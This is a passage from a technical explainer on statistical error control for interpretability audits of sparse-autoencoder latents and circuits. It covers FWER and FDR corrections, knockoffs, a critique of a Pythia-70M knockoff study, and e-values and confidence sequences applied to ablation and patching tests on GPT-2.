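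Holm's method still controls the FWER. Suppose N of the null hypotheses are true. By the same argument as for Bonferroni, the chance that any of their p-values is at or below α/N is at most α. When the auditor reaches the first of these N latents, only latents with real effects have passed so far. At least N latents therefore remain, so the cut-off is at most α/N. Unless one of the N p-values is that small, the auditor stops there without a false discovery. The gain over Bonferroni is tiny when few latents pass. After 100 discoveries among 24,576 latents, Holm's cut-off is 0.4 per cent higher than Bonferroni's.

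The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) compares the kth smallest p-value with a cut-off of kα/m. The auditor finds the largest k that passes and reports the k latents with the smallest p-values, even if some of them miss their cut-offs. Here k is 6, because the sixth p-value, 0.058, is below its cut-off of 0.06. The fourth p-value, 0.041, is above its cut-off of 0.04, but the auditor still reports that latent because the sixth one passes.

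If the auditor reports every latent with a p-value of at most t, chance should produce no more than mt false discoveries on average. Dividing mt by the length of the list gives an estimate of the false share. With t = 0.058, that is 0.58 false discoveries among six latents, or 9.7 per cent. Stopping at 0.041 would give 0.41 among four, or 10.3 per cent, which is slightly too high. BH chooses the longest list whose estimate is at most α. The estimate tends to be too high because it treats all m latents as null. If the tests are independent and only a share π₀ of the null hypotheses are true, Hemerik shows that the FDR is π₀α.

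BH can yield many more discoveries than methods that control the FWER. From 279 p-values about property sales, Hemerik made 36 discoveries with Holm and 58 with BH, both at 0.05. The difference grows with the number of real effects. If a tenth of 24,576 latents pass BH, its p-value cut-off is about 2,458 times Bonferroni's.

Because the FDR is an average, BH doesn't guarantee that at most 10 per cent of these six latents are false. A single false latent would be 17 per cent of the list. With an FDR of 10 per cent, there can still be a 20 per cent chance that at least half the list is false, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

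The average also includes data sets for which BH reports nothing, and these count as having no false discoveries. Suppose an auditor runs BH at 0.05 separately for each of 100 behaviours, and no latent is related to any of them. On average, up to about five of these searches will return a list, and every latent on those lists will be a false discovery. An auditor who intends to present only the behaviours with results should put all the p-values into one BH run.

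### What correlated latents do to the guarantees

Holm's method, like Bonferroni, controls the FWER however the latents are correlated, though positive correlation makes both stricter than necessary.

BH's guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have a kind of positive dependence called PRDS. Roughly, PRDS means that a higher p-value for a latent unrelated to failures never makes high p-values for the other latents less likely. Near-copies fit this description, but feature splitting also produces latents that largely exclude one another, such as one for India and one for Japan. If the India latent happens to be unusually active on failures, the Japan latent tends to be less active on them. In a one-sided test for higher activity on failures, one p-value falls as the other rises, which violates PRDS.

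How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests about 10,000 latents at once and considers their dependence too complicated to assume PRDS. But Hemerik thinks BH often controls the FDR in practice, especially with two-sided tests.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction (BY) is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides every BH cut-off by H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, so the auditor compares the k-th smallest p-value with kα/(mH). For ten tests, H is about 2.93, and only one latent in the table passes, fewer than with Bonferroni, even though Bonferroni gives the stronger guarantee. BY's cut-off exceeds Bonferroni's only when k is greater than H. For 24,576 latents, H is about 10.7, so an auditor who expects fewer than 11 discoveries should use Holm instead.

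BY also gives an upper limit on BH's FDR under any correlations. Running BY at α is the same as running BH at α/H, so BH at 0.05 on 24,576 latents has an FDR of at most 0.05 × 10.7, or 53 per cent. The FDR for real latents may be far below this limit, but the p-values alone are not enough to confirm that.

*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) shows how many discoveries the correction can remove. The paper compares pairs of classes in a network's internal representations during training, with 45 dependent tests at a time. BH made 2,707 discoveries, and BY kept only 254, all from the earliest stage of training. Part of the loss came from coarse p-values, which could not go below 2/256. At a level of 0.05, BY could report a discovery only if at least 31 of the 45 p-values were at that minimum, whereas eight were enough for BH.

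### Limiting the false share in one list

Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, worry that many interpretability findings rest on a few examples or on qualitative judgement. They suggest that statisticians develop multiple-testing frameworks for screening thousands of neurons. Carlson, an econometrician, proposes a detailed method for latents, though it is meant for studying what people write in surveys and experiments. Carlson uses an SAE to record whether each of about 10,000 latents was active anywhere in a text, then tests which of these yes-or-no entries differ between two groups of texts. An auditor could use the same method to compare failures with successes.

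The method controls the k-FWER, which is the probability of k or more false discoveries. With k = 1 this is the ordinary FWER, and a larger k gives more power. The cut-off comes from simulated noise:

1. For each text, work out how far each latent's value is from that latent's average.
2. Draw one random number per text from a bell curve centred on zero, and multiply all of that text's deviations by it.
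3. Add up the results for each latent, and record the k-th largest total.
4. Repeat this many times, and choose a cut-off that only a share α of the recorded totals exceed.

All the latents in a text share one random number, so the simulated noise has the same correlations as the data. The auditor doesn't have to assume independence or allow for the worst case, as BY does. Carlson proves that the method works in large samples even if latents far outnumber texts, but only for small k. To check whether k is too large, an auditor can assign the texts to the two groups at random. Every discovery is then false, so the guarantee fails if there are many more than k.

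An auditor can turn this into a limit on the share of false discoveries. Suppose the method makes 100 discoveries with k = 5 and α = 0.05. With 95 per cent confidence, at most four are false. The auditor can then add the next six latents in the ranking without testing them further. Even if all six are false, at most ten of the 106 latents are false, or 9.4 per cent.

Statisticians call this control of false discovery exceedance. It limits how often the false share of a list is above 10 per cent, whereas the FDR limits only the average share. It is better suited to an SAE with many near-copies, where the average share can be low even if an occasional list has a very high one. The disadvantage is that with k = 5, the auditor reports nothing if there are fewer than 40 discoveries, because four of them could be false, which would be more than 10 per cent of the list.

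Hemerik describes another method for people who want to pick from a list after seeing it. It gives a lower bound on the number of real effects in every subset, and with 95 per cent confidence all the bounds are correct at once. On 4,088 p-values from data about riboflavin production, a standard FWER method made 54 discoveries. By these bounds, there were at least 104 real effects overall, including at least 90 among the 100 smallest p-values. A regulator could choose five latents by their labels and look up their bound, though it might be zero. This version of the method relies on an inequality that holds under PRDS, so latents that exclude one another could cause problems here too.

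### How knockoffs work

The methods above test each latent separately, so they don't account for confounding, as when most failed prompts mention money. A more useful null hypothesis is that a latent carries no information about failure beyond what the other latents provide. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, point out that valid p-values for this hypothesis are hard to obtain when there are many variables and nobody knows how the outcome depends on them. Their method, Model-X knockoffs, controls the FDR without p-values.

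The analyst generates a synthetic partner, or knockoff, for every latent without looking at the outcome. The knockoffs must satisfy an exchange property, which means that swapping any set of latents with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the latents and knockoffs unchanged. For example, the knockoff of latent 5 must be related to latent 8 in the same way as latent 5 is. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) emphasises that this requirement is stronger than imitating each latent separately. A shuffled copy of latent 5 has the right values but loses the relation to latent 8. If latent 8 were truly related to the outcome, latent 5 could then appear more important than its shuffled copy merely because it is correlated with latent 8.

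Next, the analyst fits a model that predicts the outcome from all the latents and knockoffs together. A common choice is a regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Each latent gets a score:

W = |latent's coefficient| − |knockoff's coefficient|

A large positive W suggests that the latent carries information of its own. Other measures of importance, including ones from a neural network, can replace the coefficients as long as swapping a latent with its knockoff reverses the sign of its W and leaves every other W unchanged.

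If a latent is null, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. Given the other latents, it has no relation to the outcome, and neither does its knockoff, because the analyst made the knockoff without using the outcome. The exchange property makes the two interchangeable in their relation to everything else, so the data with the two swapped are exactly as probable as the actual data. Swapping them changes W to −W, so a value of 0.3 is exactly as probable as −0.3. The same argument works for any group of null latents, so the signs of their W values behave like independent flips of a fair coin.

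Negative values can therefore be used to estimate the number of false discoveries. If an auditor reports every latent with W of at least t, the number of null latents among them should be about the number of null latents with W at or below −t. The auditor doesn't know which latents are null, but can count all those at or below −t, which can only make the estimate more cautious. For a target FDR of q, the knockoff+ threshold is the smallest t for which:

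(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Suppose 40 latents have W of at least 0.3 and three have W of −0.3 or below. The ratio is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1, which just passes at q = 0.1. If lowering t to 0.2 raises the counts to 55 and seven, the ratio becomes (1 + 7)/55, or about 0.15, which is too high. The added one in the numerator is necessary for the FDR guarantee. Without it, the method controls only a modified FDR that is more lenient for short lists.

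The 1 added to the numerator also sets a minimum length for the list. Even with no values at or below −t, the ratio is 1 divided by the number of latents reported, so at q = 0.1 knockoff+ must report at least ten latents or none. It can't report only five latents, however strong the evidence for them. It is therefore a screening method and unsuitable for a claim about a single latent.

### Making knockoffs for latents

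Knockoffs are easiest to make when the variables jointly follow a Gaussian distribution with a known covariance matrix Σ. The analyst draws each knockoff to have the same covariance with every other variable as its original has. Its covariance with its own original is lower than the original's variance by s. A larger s makes the knockoff and its original easier to tell apart, which increases power, but Σ limits how large s can be.

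Near-copies make this limit severe. Suppose two latents each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. If every latent gets the same s, as in the simplest construction, s can't be more than 0.02, so each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. The method then has little power for any latent, including those without copies. Also, if two latents are identical, neither adds information once the other is known, so both are null even if they track what makes the model fail. Grouping such latents before the test, as described earlier, avoids both problems.

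The FDR guarantee holds for any relation between latents and outcome, but it requires the analyst to know the joint distribution of the latents. Candès and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is plenty of unlabelled data. Auditors can collect such data, because they can record latents on as much text as they like without knowing where the model fails. But the covariance matrix for 24,576 latents has about 302 million distinct entries, and covariances fully describe a distribution only if it is Gaussian. Candès and colleagues found in early experiments that the method tolerated an estimated distribution. Hemerik warns that with many variables and an unknown covariance matrix, the FDR may be well above the target.

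### The Pythia-70M study

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar ran the model on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, kept the 512 latents with the highest average activity, made Gaussian knockoffs for them, and fitted a penalised logistic regression to predict the label. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents.

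The knockoff+ formula implies that at most 11 latents had W at or below −0.158, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio to 0.101. If the knockoffs were valid, the 129 selected latents would be a good list for follow-up. But the paper claims more than that, and several of its claims don't hold.

According to the paper, researchers using the method can report that at most 10 per cent of the 129 are false. Even with perfect knockoffs, the 10 per cent limit would apply only to the average share of false features over repeated studies. These knockoffs were imperfect because they were Gaussian. SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. For example, the latent with the third-highest W was active on only 5 per cent of the sentences. A Gaussian knockoff is sometimes negative and almost never exactly zero, so swapping it with the latent changes the distribution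 and violates the exchange property. According to the abstract, the guarantee relies on a Gaussian substitute for the real distribution, but according to the introduction, the method does not assume normality.

This mismatch can cause false discoveries. Suppose sentiment depends on whether latent A is active, not on how strongly. Latent B is usually active on the same sentences but carries no information about sentiment beyond what A provides. The regression includes A's strength but not whether A is active, so B improves the fit by marking sentences where A is weakly active. A valid knockoff of B would improve it just as much. A Gaussian knockoff has the right covariance with A but doesn't drop to zero when A does, so it improves the fit less. B's W will then tend to be positive even though B is null, so counting negative values will underestimate the number of false discoveries.

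We can't tell from the reported scores whether this happened. If all 512 latents were null and the knockoffs were valid, about 256 W values would be positive, give or take 11. The actual count was 332. Real signals would produce such an excess, but faulty knockoffs could too.

Enkhbayar also concludes that about 25 per cent of these latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations. The 75 per cent figure doesn't follow, because the method may have missed latents that have weak effects or near-copies. Even if the knockoffs were valid, null latents would have positive and negative values equally often. Only 180 of the paper's 512 values were not positive, so no more than about 360 latents, or 70 per cent, would be null. A latent that is null for the sentiment of film reviews may also be essential for something else the model does.

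A negative W means that a latent's knockoff scored higher than the latent itself. A knockoff contains no information about sentiment that the original latents lack, so this can happen only by chance or because the knockoff is a poor one. The method uses the chance cases to estimate how many null latents scored higher than their knockoffs by chance. The paper describes latents with strongly negative W (the five lowest values were between −0.445 and −0.297) as "actively misleading" for the task. If negative values did identify a special class of misleading latents, they couldn't be used to estimate false discoveries.

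The study chose the 512 most active latents in advance without using the sentiment labels, so the FDR guarantee still holds. But the conclusion is narrower, because the study examined only 1.6 per cent of the dictionary and left out rarely active latents, which may include the ones an auditor cares about most. The choice also changed the null hypothesis. A selected latent supposedly has information about sentiment that the other 511 lack, but it could still be a stand-in for one of the 32,256 latents that the study left out.

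Other figures in the paper are weaker evidence than they seem. The average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute value of W among the rest. Part of this gap is inevitable because the method selects latents with high W. Even if the scores were normally distributed noise, taking the top quarter would give a ratio of about two. The classifier's 77.4 per cent accuracy was measured on the sentences used to fit it, so it may be lower on new ones.

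The knockoffs also came from a single random seed, and a second draw could produce a different list, especially among latents close to the threshold. *SelectPFN* (2026), a paper on variable selection, mentions existing remedies for two of these weaknesses. Derandomisation makes the result less dependent on a single draw, and deep knockoffs are designed for non-Gaussian variables. Deep knockoffs would still have to reproduce the exact zeros and the way latents switch on and off together, which may be difficult for thousands of latents.

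### FDR control on larger models

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used BH on four models with up to 9 billion parameters (GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B). They scored each latent's importance with a measure that accounts for dependence between latents, and applied BH separately to each task, including arithmetic, naming capitals and IOI. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and kept another 1,755 for evaluation. The main analysis covers 756 pairs of a selected latent and a task, of which 457 are from Gemma-2-9B and only 23 from Llama.

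This avoids Gaussian knockoffs, but the FDR guarantee again depends on how the p-values are correlated. The guarantee also applies to each task's list separately, so the share of false features across all the lists combined could be higher. Guo and colleagues add that controlling selection errors does not show what happens when someone intervenes on the selected latents.

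## Gathering evidence while the search is still running

Testing the effect of intervening on a latent takes model runs, and an auditor with a long list won't want to use the same number on every latent. The auditor could save runs by ablating a latent on a few dozen prompts, looking at the result and deciding whether to continue. But the guarantees described so far assume that the auditor fixed the number of prompts beforehand, and an ordinary p-value is not valid if the decision to stop depends on the results.

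### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a latent plays no part in a behaviour. An auditor ablates it on 50 prompts and tests at the 0.05 level whether the logit difference has changed. If the result isn't significant, the auditor adds another 50 prompts and tests again on all of them. The chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent with one test, but it rises to 8.3 per cent with two and about 19 per cent with ten. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, reports simulations in which 100 repeated tests on accumulating data gave false positives in 37.6 per cent of studies. For 24,576 irrelevant latents, that would mean about 9,200 false discoveries, compared with the 1,229 expected from testing each latent once.

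Collecting more data doesn't prevent false alarms. The average effect of the ablation gets closer to zero as prompts accumulate, but its standard error shrinks too, so the ratio of the two keeps fluctuating and eventually passes any fixed cut-off. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), which is about experiments comparing two versions of a website, notes that the false alarm rate approaches 100 per cent as the maximum length of the experiment grows.

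Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace complaints about checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data back to the 1940s. They also cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56 per cent of whom admitted to doing this. A well-known study of "power posing" was run this way. Its lead author later described testing about 25 people, then ten, seven and five more, and checking the effect along the way, which had seemed at the time like a way to save money. An auditor who pays for computing time has the same incentive.

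An auditor who plans ten looks at the data can correct for ten, but that correction doesn't cover an eleventh look that somebody adds because the tenth was promising. Bayesian statistics only partly solves this problem. Ramdas and colleagues accept that planned peeking does no harm if the prior expresses what the analyst believed before seeing any data, but they warn that problems arise quickly with default priors.

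### A gambler's capital as evidence

A test can be treated as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. The gambler can't borrow, so the capital never falls below zero. If the null hypothesis is true, no strategy makes money on average, so a large capital is evidence against it.

For example, the null hypothesis might be that ablating a latent is as likely to raise the logit difference on a prompt as to lower it. Before each prompt, the gambler stakes half the current capital on "lower". The capital is multiplied by 1.5 if the logit difference falls and by 0.5 if it rises. If each is equally likely, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. The table shows the capital after 20 prompts, next to the p-value from an ordinary one-sided test with 20 prompts planned in advance:

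| Prompts on which the logit difference fell | Capital | Ordinary p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 13 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 13.7 | 0.021 |
| 16 | 41 | 0.006 |
| 18 | 369 | 0.0002 |

The final capital is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Under the null hypothesis, an e-value of 20 or more has a probability of at most 1/20, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. An auditor can therefore reject the null hypothesis at level α when the e-value reaches 1/α. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, but it is often larger than necessary. With 15 falls out of 20, the ordinary test is significant at 0.05, but the gambler's e-value of 13.7 is below the 20 needed to reject at that level.

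In return, the auditor may check the results after every prompt. Suppose the gambler quits as soon as the capital reaches 20. Quitting is another strategy, so it can't make money on average under the null hypothesis either. If the gambler had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, the average capital would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The same argument gives Ville's inequality, which is that under the null hypothesis, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the game goes on.

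The gambler's capital over time is an e-process, a sequence of non-negative values that each depend only on the data so far. Whenever the auditor stops, for whatever reason, the current value is an e-value. If the null hypothesis covers many possible distributions, the gambler can play a separate game against each one and report the smallest capital. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds e-processes for audits in which the choice of the next test may depend on all earlier results.

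The gambler may change the stake between outcomes, but has to set it before seeing the next one. If ablation lowers the logit difference on 80 per cent of prompts, the capital grows fastest in the long run when the gambler stakes 60 per cent of it each time. The auditor doesn't know the true rate beforehand, but can estimate it from earlier prompts. Staking everything is a mistake, because a single loss permanently reduces the capital to zero.

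The bets must also be fair given everything the auditor has already seen. Someone who picks a latent because it did well on 100 prompts can't then bet on those same prompts. An e-process also doesn't remove the problem of near-duplicate prompts, since the capital grows as if each were new evidence.

E-values are easy to combine. If a first batch of prompts gives an e-value of 3, which is weak evidence, and a colleague later gets 8 on fresh prompts, the combined e-value is their product, 24. This holds even if the colleague decided to continue because of the 3. Multiplying e-values requires each bet to be fair given the earlier results, but averaging them is valid whatever the dependence between them, provided the auditor chooses the weights without looking at the data.

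Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give a simple e-value that is valid even when observations are correlated. If the null hypothesis is that a non-negative quantity averages at most μ, the e-value is the observed average divided by μ. Suppose an auditor's null hypothesis is that a latent is active on at most 1 per cent of tokens, and it is active on 8 per cent of a sample. The e-value is 8, whether the sample is 6,000 unrelated tokens or 300 prompts in which neighbouring tokens behave alike.

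### Confidence sequences

An auditor may also want to know how large an effect is. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true value in 95 per cent of experiments whose sample size is fixed in advance. A 95 per cent confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and with 95 per cent probability all of them contain the true value. The auditor can therefore watch the interval shrink and stop when it is narrow enough, or when it excludes zero.

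A confidence sequence can be built by imagining a separate gambler betting against each possible value of the effect. At any moment, the interval consists of the values whose gamblers haven't yet multiplied their starting money by 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the gambler betting against the true value has at most an α chance of ever reaching that multiple, so the true value stays in the interval with probability at least 1 − α.

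At the same sample size, these intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but stopping early can more than make up for this. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, studied surveys in which people choose between profiles, such as two political candidates. Compared with fixed-size designs, the chance of stopping early was often above 50 per cent, and the average saving was often more than 25 per cent of the sample. The saving depends on the effect being larger than the one the fixed design planned for.

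### Reporting many latents by their e-values

Ville's inequality covers one null hypothesis. For a search over m latents, Wang and Ramdas propose the e-BH procedure. The auditor sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(αk), and reports the top k latents. This is the same as running the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on the reciprocals of the e-values. With 89 candidates and α = 0.05, the thresholds are:

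| Number of latents reported (k) | The k-th e-value must be at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,780 |
| 2 | 890 |
| 3 | 593.3 |
| 4 | 445 |
| 5 | 356 |
| 6 | 296.7 |
| 7 | 254.3 |

So six discoveries require a sixth e-value of at least 297, compared with 20 for a single test.

Unlike BH on ordinary p-values, e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence between the latents, without a correction. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof. Suppose the procedure reports R latents. Each has an e-value of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/m times that e-value. Each null latent on the list adds 1/R to the false share of the list, so that share is at most α/m times the sum of all the null latents' e-values. Each null latent's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so if m₀ latents are null, the FDR is at most αm₀/m. This holds even for latents that exclude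 one another, such as those for India and Japan, because expected values add up in the same way whether or not the e-values are correlated.

According to *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025), the proof that e-BH controls the false discovery rate holds even if some null latents have expected e-values above 1, as long as the expected e-values of all null latents add up to at most m. e-BH can also combine repeated knockoff draws. *Network knockoffs* (2026) describes averaging each variable's e-values over the draws and applying e-BH to the averages.

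An auditor gains little by converting p-values into e-values just to use e-BH. One valid conversion is e = 1/√p − 1. With it, reporting a single latent out of 24,576 requires an e-value of 491,520, or a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹², far below the Bonferroni cut-off of 2 × 10⁻⁶. e-BH is more useful when the e-values come directly from bets, because capital can grow exponentially. If ablation lowers the logit difference on 80 per cent of prompts, a gambler who bets half their capital on a decrease each time typically multiplies their starting capital by 20 after about 16 prompts, by 297 after 31 and by 491,520 after 71.

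The auditor has to use the capital each latent has when testing stops. The auditor can stop testing a latent because its capital has just reached 400, and enter 400. But if testing continues and the capital falls to 50, the auditor can't go back and enter the peak, because the highest value reached so far is not an e-value.

### Ablating 89 latents

Enkhbayar had listed causal intervention among the validation methods that leave the multiple testing problem unsolved for latents. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera (2026) tests whether each candidate latent is causally necessary by building an e-process from paired ablations, and applies e-BH to the results to account for multiple testing.

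On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries at α = 0.05 in ten runs with different random seeds. It recovered features in proportion to the size of their causal effects. The absence of false discoveries is consistent with the guarantee, but since the guarantee allows a 5 per cent error rate, the procedure is probably cautious and will tend to miss weak features.

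On GPT-2 small and the IOI task, Khera tested 89 latents from public SAEs and recovered six. The e-BH rule implies that all six had e-values of at least 297 and that the seventh-largest was below 254.3. Published interpretations of five of the six fit the task. This is encouraging, but it would be more informative alongside the same count for the other 83 latents. If all 89 already responded to names and grammar, most of them might have fitting interpretations too.

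Knockoffs with a Gaussian fit recovered none of the 89 on the same data. This is weaker evidence against knockoffs than it sounds, because the two methods test different null hypotheses. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information beyond the others, whereas Khera's method tests the effect of removing it. Two identical latents are both null for knockoffs, but ablating either one could still lower the logit difference. Conversely, the "keys" latent from Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit was strongly associated with failure, but removing it made no useful difference.

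The length of the list may also matter. If Khera ran knockoff+ at the same 5 per cent target, the method could not have returned a list of six, because its minimum list length at that target is 20.

### Certifying a score

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to the scores researchers report for circuits and other explanations. Evaluators often check such a score repeatedly as interventions accumulate, for example after 100, 500 and 1,000, and then publish one number without an interval.

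Asiaee's evaluator first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The claim is then about the average score over those two distributions. For activation patching in IOI, the score is the recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference in one of the three runs. Asiaee clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, because the simplest guarantees require a bounded score. This can change the mean. If a patch recovers 0.6 on half the prompts and 1.4 on the other half, the mean is 1.0 before clipping and 0.8 after.

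The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the number of independent trials, n, is fixed in advance, the half-width at confidence 1 − δ is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). To allow monitoring, Asiaee divides the permitted error δ over all possible sample sizes, giving sample size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ, so the chance that any interval ever misses the true average is at most δ. With 738 trials, the half-width is 0.05 for the fixed interval and about 0.11 for the monitored one, which needs 4,172 trials to reach 0.05.

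Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible, half of them 0 and half 1, while betting intervals adapt to the scores that occur. For every candidate average m, a gambler's capital is multiplied after each trial by 1 + λ(score − m), where λ is a stake between −½ and ½ that depends only on earlier trials. If every score is 1, betting against an average of 0.90 multiplies the capital by at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05 per trial, so reaching 20 takes at least 62 trials. In Asiaee's experiments, where λ starts at zero and has to adjust, certifying a perfect score at 0.90 took 64 trials with betting and 889 with Hoeffding.

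In the first experiment, Asiaee took a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and reduced its second hidden layer from 512 units to fewer. Each trial used two images. Some of the remaining units, chosen at random, received their values from the second image, in both the original and the reduced network, and the score was whether the two networks then predicted the same digit. The chance of swapping each unit is part of the declared distribution, and it made a large difference. These are the results for networks reduced to 256 units, at 95 per cent confidence:

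| How the units were reduced | Agreement, 50% swapped | Agreement, 10% swapped | Trials to certify 0.90 at 10%: Hoeffding | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed those that varied least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merged units | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Removed at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

A fourth method, hard pruning, agreed with the original on only about a tenth of trials. No reduced network came near 0.90 when half the units were swapped, but all three in the table were certified when a tenth were swapped, including the one that lost half its units at random. "Certified at 0.90" therefore means little without the declared distribution, and an auditor should also check how a random reduction scores.

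Narrower intervals also help when comparing explanations. Asiaee ran merging and random removal on the same trials, with half the units swapped, and estimated a difference of 0.033 between them. The Hoeffding interval had a half-width of 0.067 and the betting interval had one of 0.016, so only the betting interval excluded zero. The choice of score also mattered at that swap rate. In one comparison, agreement on the predicted digit was 0.674, while a measure based on the full set of predicted probabilities was 0.578, and their intervals didn't overlap.

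Asiaee also tested the guarantee by checking the interval after every ten trials and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Over 500 repetitions, the 95 per cent betting intervals contained the true value 96.6 per cent of the time. The Hoeffding intervals always contained it, which shows that they are wider than necessary.

### The IOI circuits

In the second experiment, Asiaee measured the recovery from patching circuits of five sizes in GPT-2 small:

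| Heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery | Samples to certify 0.90 (betting) | Samples to certify 0.95 (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

Hoeffding intervals needed nearly 2,000 samples to certify the three largest circuits at 0.90 and had not certified the other two after 2,000. At that point, the half-width was about 0.070 for Hoeffding intervals and 0.005 for betting intervals.

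Certification at 0.95 takes much longer because the true values are so close to that threshold. A gambler who bets against 0.95 when the average is 0.959 wins very little per trial. A failure to certify may therefore mean only that the auditor used too few samples. With the same recovery, the seven-head circuit would have failed at 0.95 with 1,000 samples and passed with 2,000.

### Aiming the search at failures

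An evaluator who has seen a few failures may naturally try more interventions like them, and a plain average over those trials would exaggerate the failure rate. Asiaee corrects for this with importance weights. Most trials come from the declared distribution. The rest, 30 per cent in the main experiments, come from any distribution the evaluator likes, as long as the evaluator chooses it before seeing the next score. The method multiplies each result by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution, divided by its probability under the mixture of the two distributions.

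Suppose one type of intervention makes up 1 per cent of the declared distribution and always fails, while no other type ever fails. The evaluator devotes half of the targeted trials to it. It then makes up 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 15.7 per cent, of all trials, and the raw failure rate is also 15.7 per cent. Each of these failures gets a weight of 0.01/0.157, or about 0.064, which brings the estimate back to 1 per cent. At least 70 per cent of the sampling follows the declared distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which stops a single trial from dominating the average.

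In Asiaee's tests on MNIST, which used five random seeds, the targeted search took more trials at the median than ordinary random sampling. To show that a network with a true agreement of about 0.55 was below 0.70, random sampling took a median of 88 trials, a sampler that favoured units with large outgoing weights took 201, and one that learned from past failures took 118. Certifying a network at 0.90 when its agreement was about 0.92 took medians of 1,217, 1,708 and 3,800 trials, respectively.

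The first comparison barely tests learning from failures, though. That sampler updated only after every 100 trials, so its median run ended 18 trials after the first update. Nearly half of all trials were also failures, so they were easy to find without targeting. Targeting should help more when failures are rare, which is the case that usually matters to an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour. For now, the weights are best seen as a way to make a targeted search valid, and it remains to be shown that such a search is faster.

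### The cost of many claims

Each of these guarantees covers one claim that the evaluator chose in advance. Asiaee warns that intervals for the best-looking of many candidates are too optimistic, and suggests a Bonferroni correction. By Hoeffding's formula, a half-width of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence requires ln(40)/0.005, or 738 samples, for a single claim. With a Bonferroni correction for 24,576 latents, it requires ln(40 × 24,576)/0.005, or about 2,760 samples, for each latent. If the evaluator also wants to check the results as samples come in, these figures rise to 4,172 and about 6,360.

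With the correction, the number of samples needed per latent grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. The search takes so much compute mainly because every latent has to be tested. At 2,760 samples each, 24,576 latents need about 68 million ablated or patched runs, and they would need 18 million even without the correction.

Confidence sequences can reduce this, because the auditor can stop testing a latent as soon as its interval rules out an effect large enough to matter. Most latents presumably have almost no effect on any one behaviour, so testing would stop early for most of them. Asiaee also suggests replacing Bonferroni with e-BH, as Khera does, if the auditor can accept a list with a small share of false discoveries.

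### Precise estimates of the wrong quantity

Asiaee distinguishes estimation, measuring a declared quantity accurately, from identification, showing that this quantity captures the causal structure of interest. Confidence sequences solve only the estimation problem.

In the IOI results, three name mover heads recover 96.4 per cent of the clean logit difference, almost as much as 13 heads. But the name movers come late in the circuit, so copying their outputs from the clean run into the corrupted run also brings in the results of what earlier heads computed. The high recovery therefore doesn't mean that three heads carry out the task by themselves, and 100,000 more samples would only make the recovery estimate more precise.

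## Testing a whole circuit

A circuit's recovery score alone doesn't show whether the circuit is any good, however precisely an auditor measures it. The IOI circuit keeps 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's performance, but a meaningless circuit might also score high, and perhaps a real one should reach 100. In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned these concerns into five hypothesis tests and applied them to six circuits that other researchers had described.

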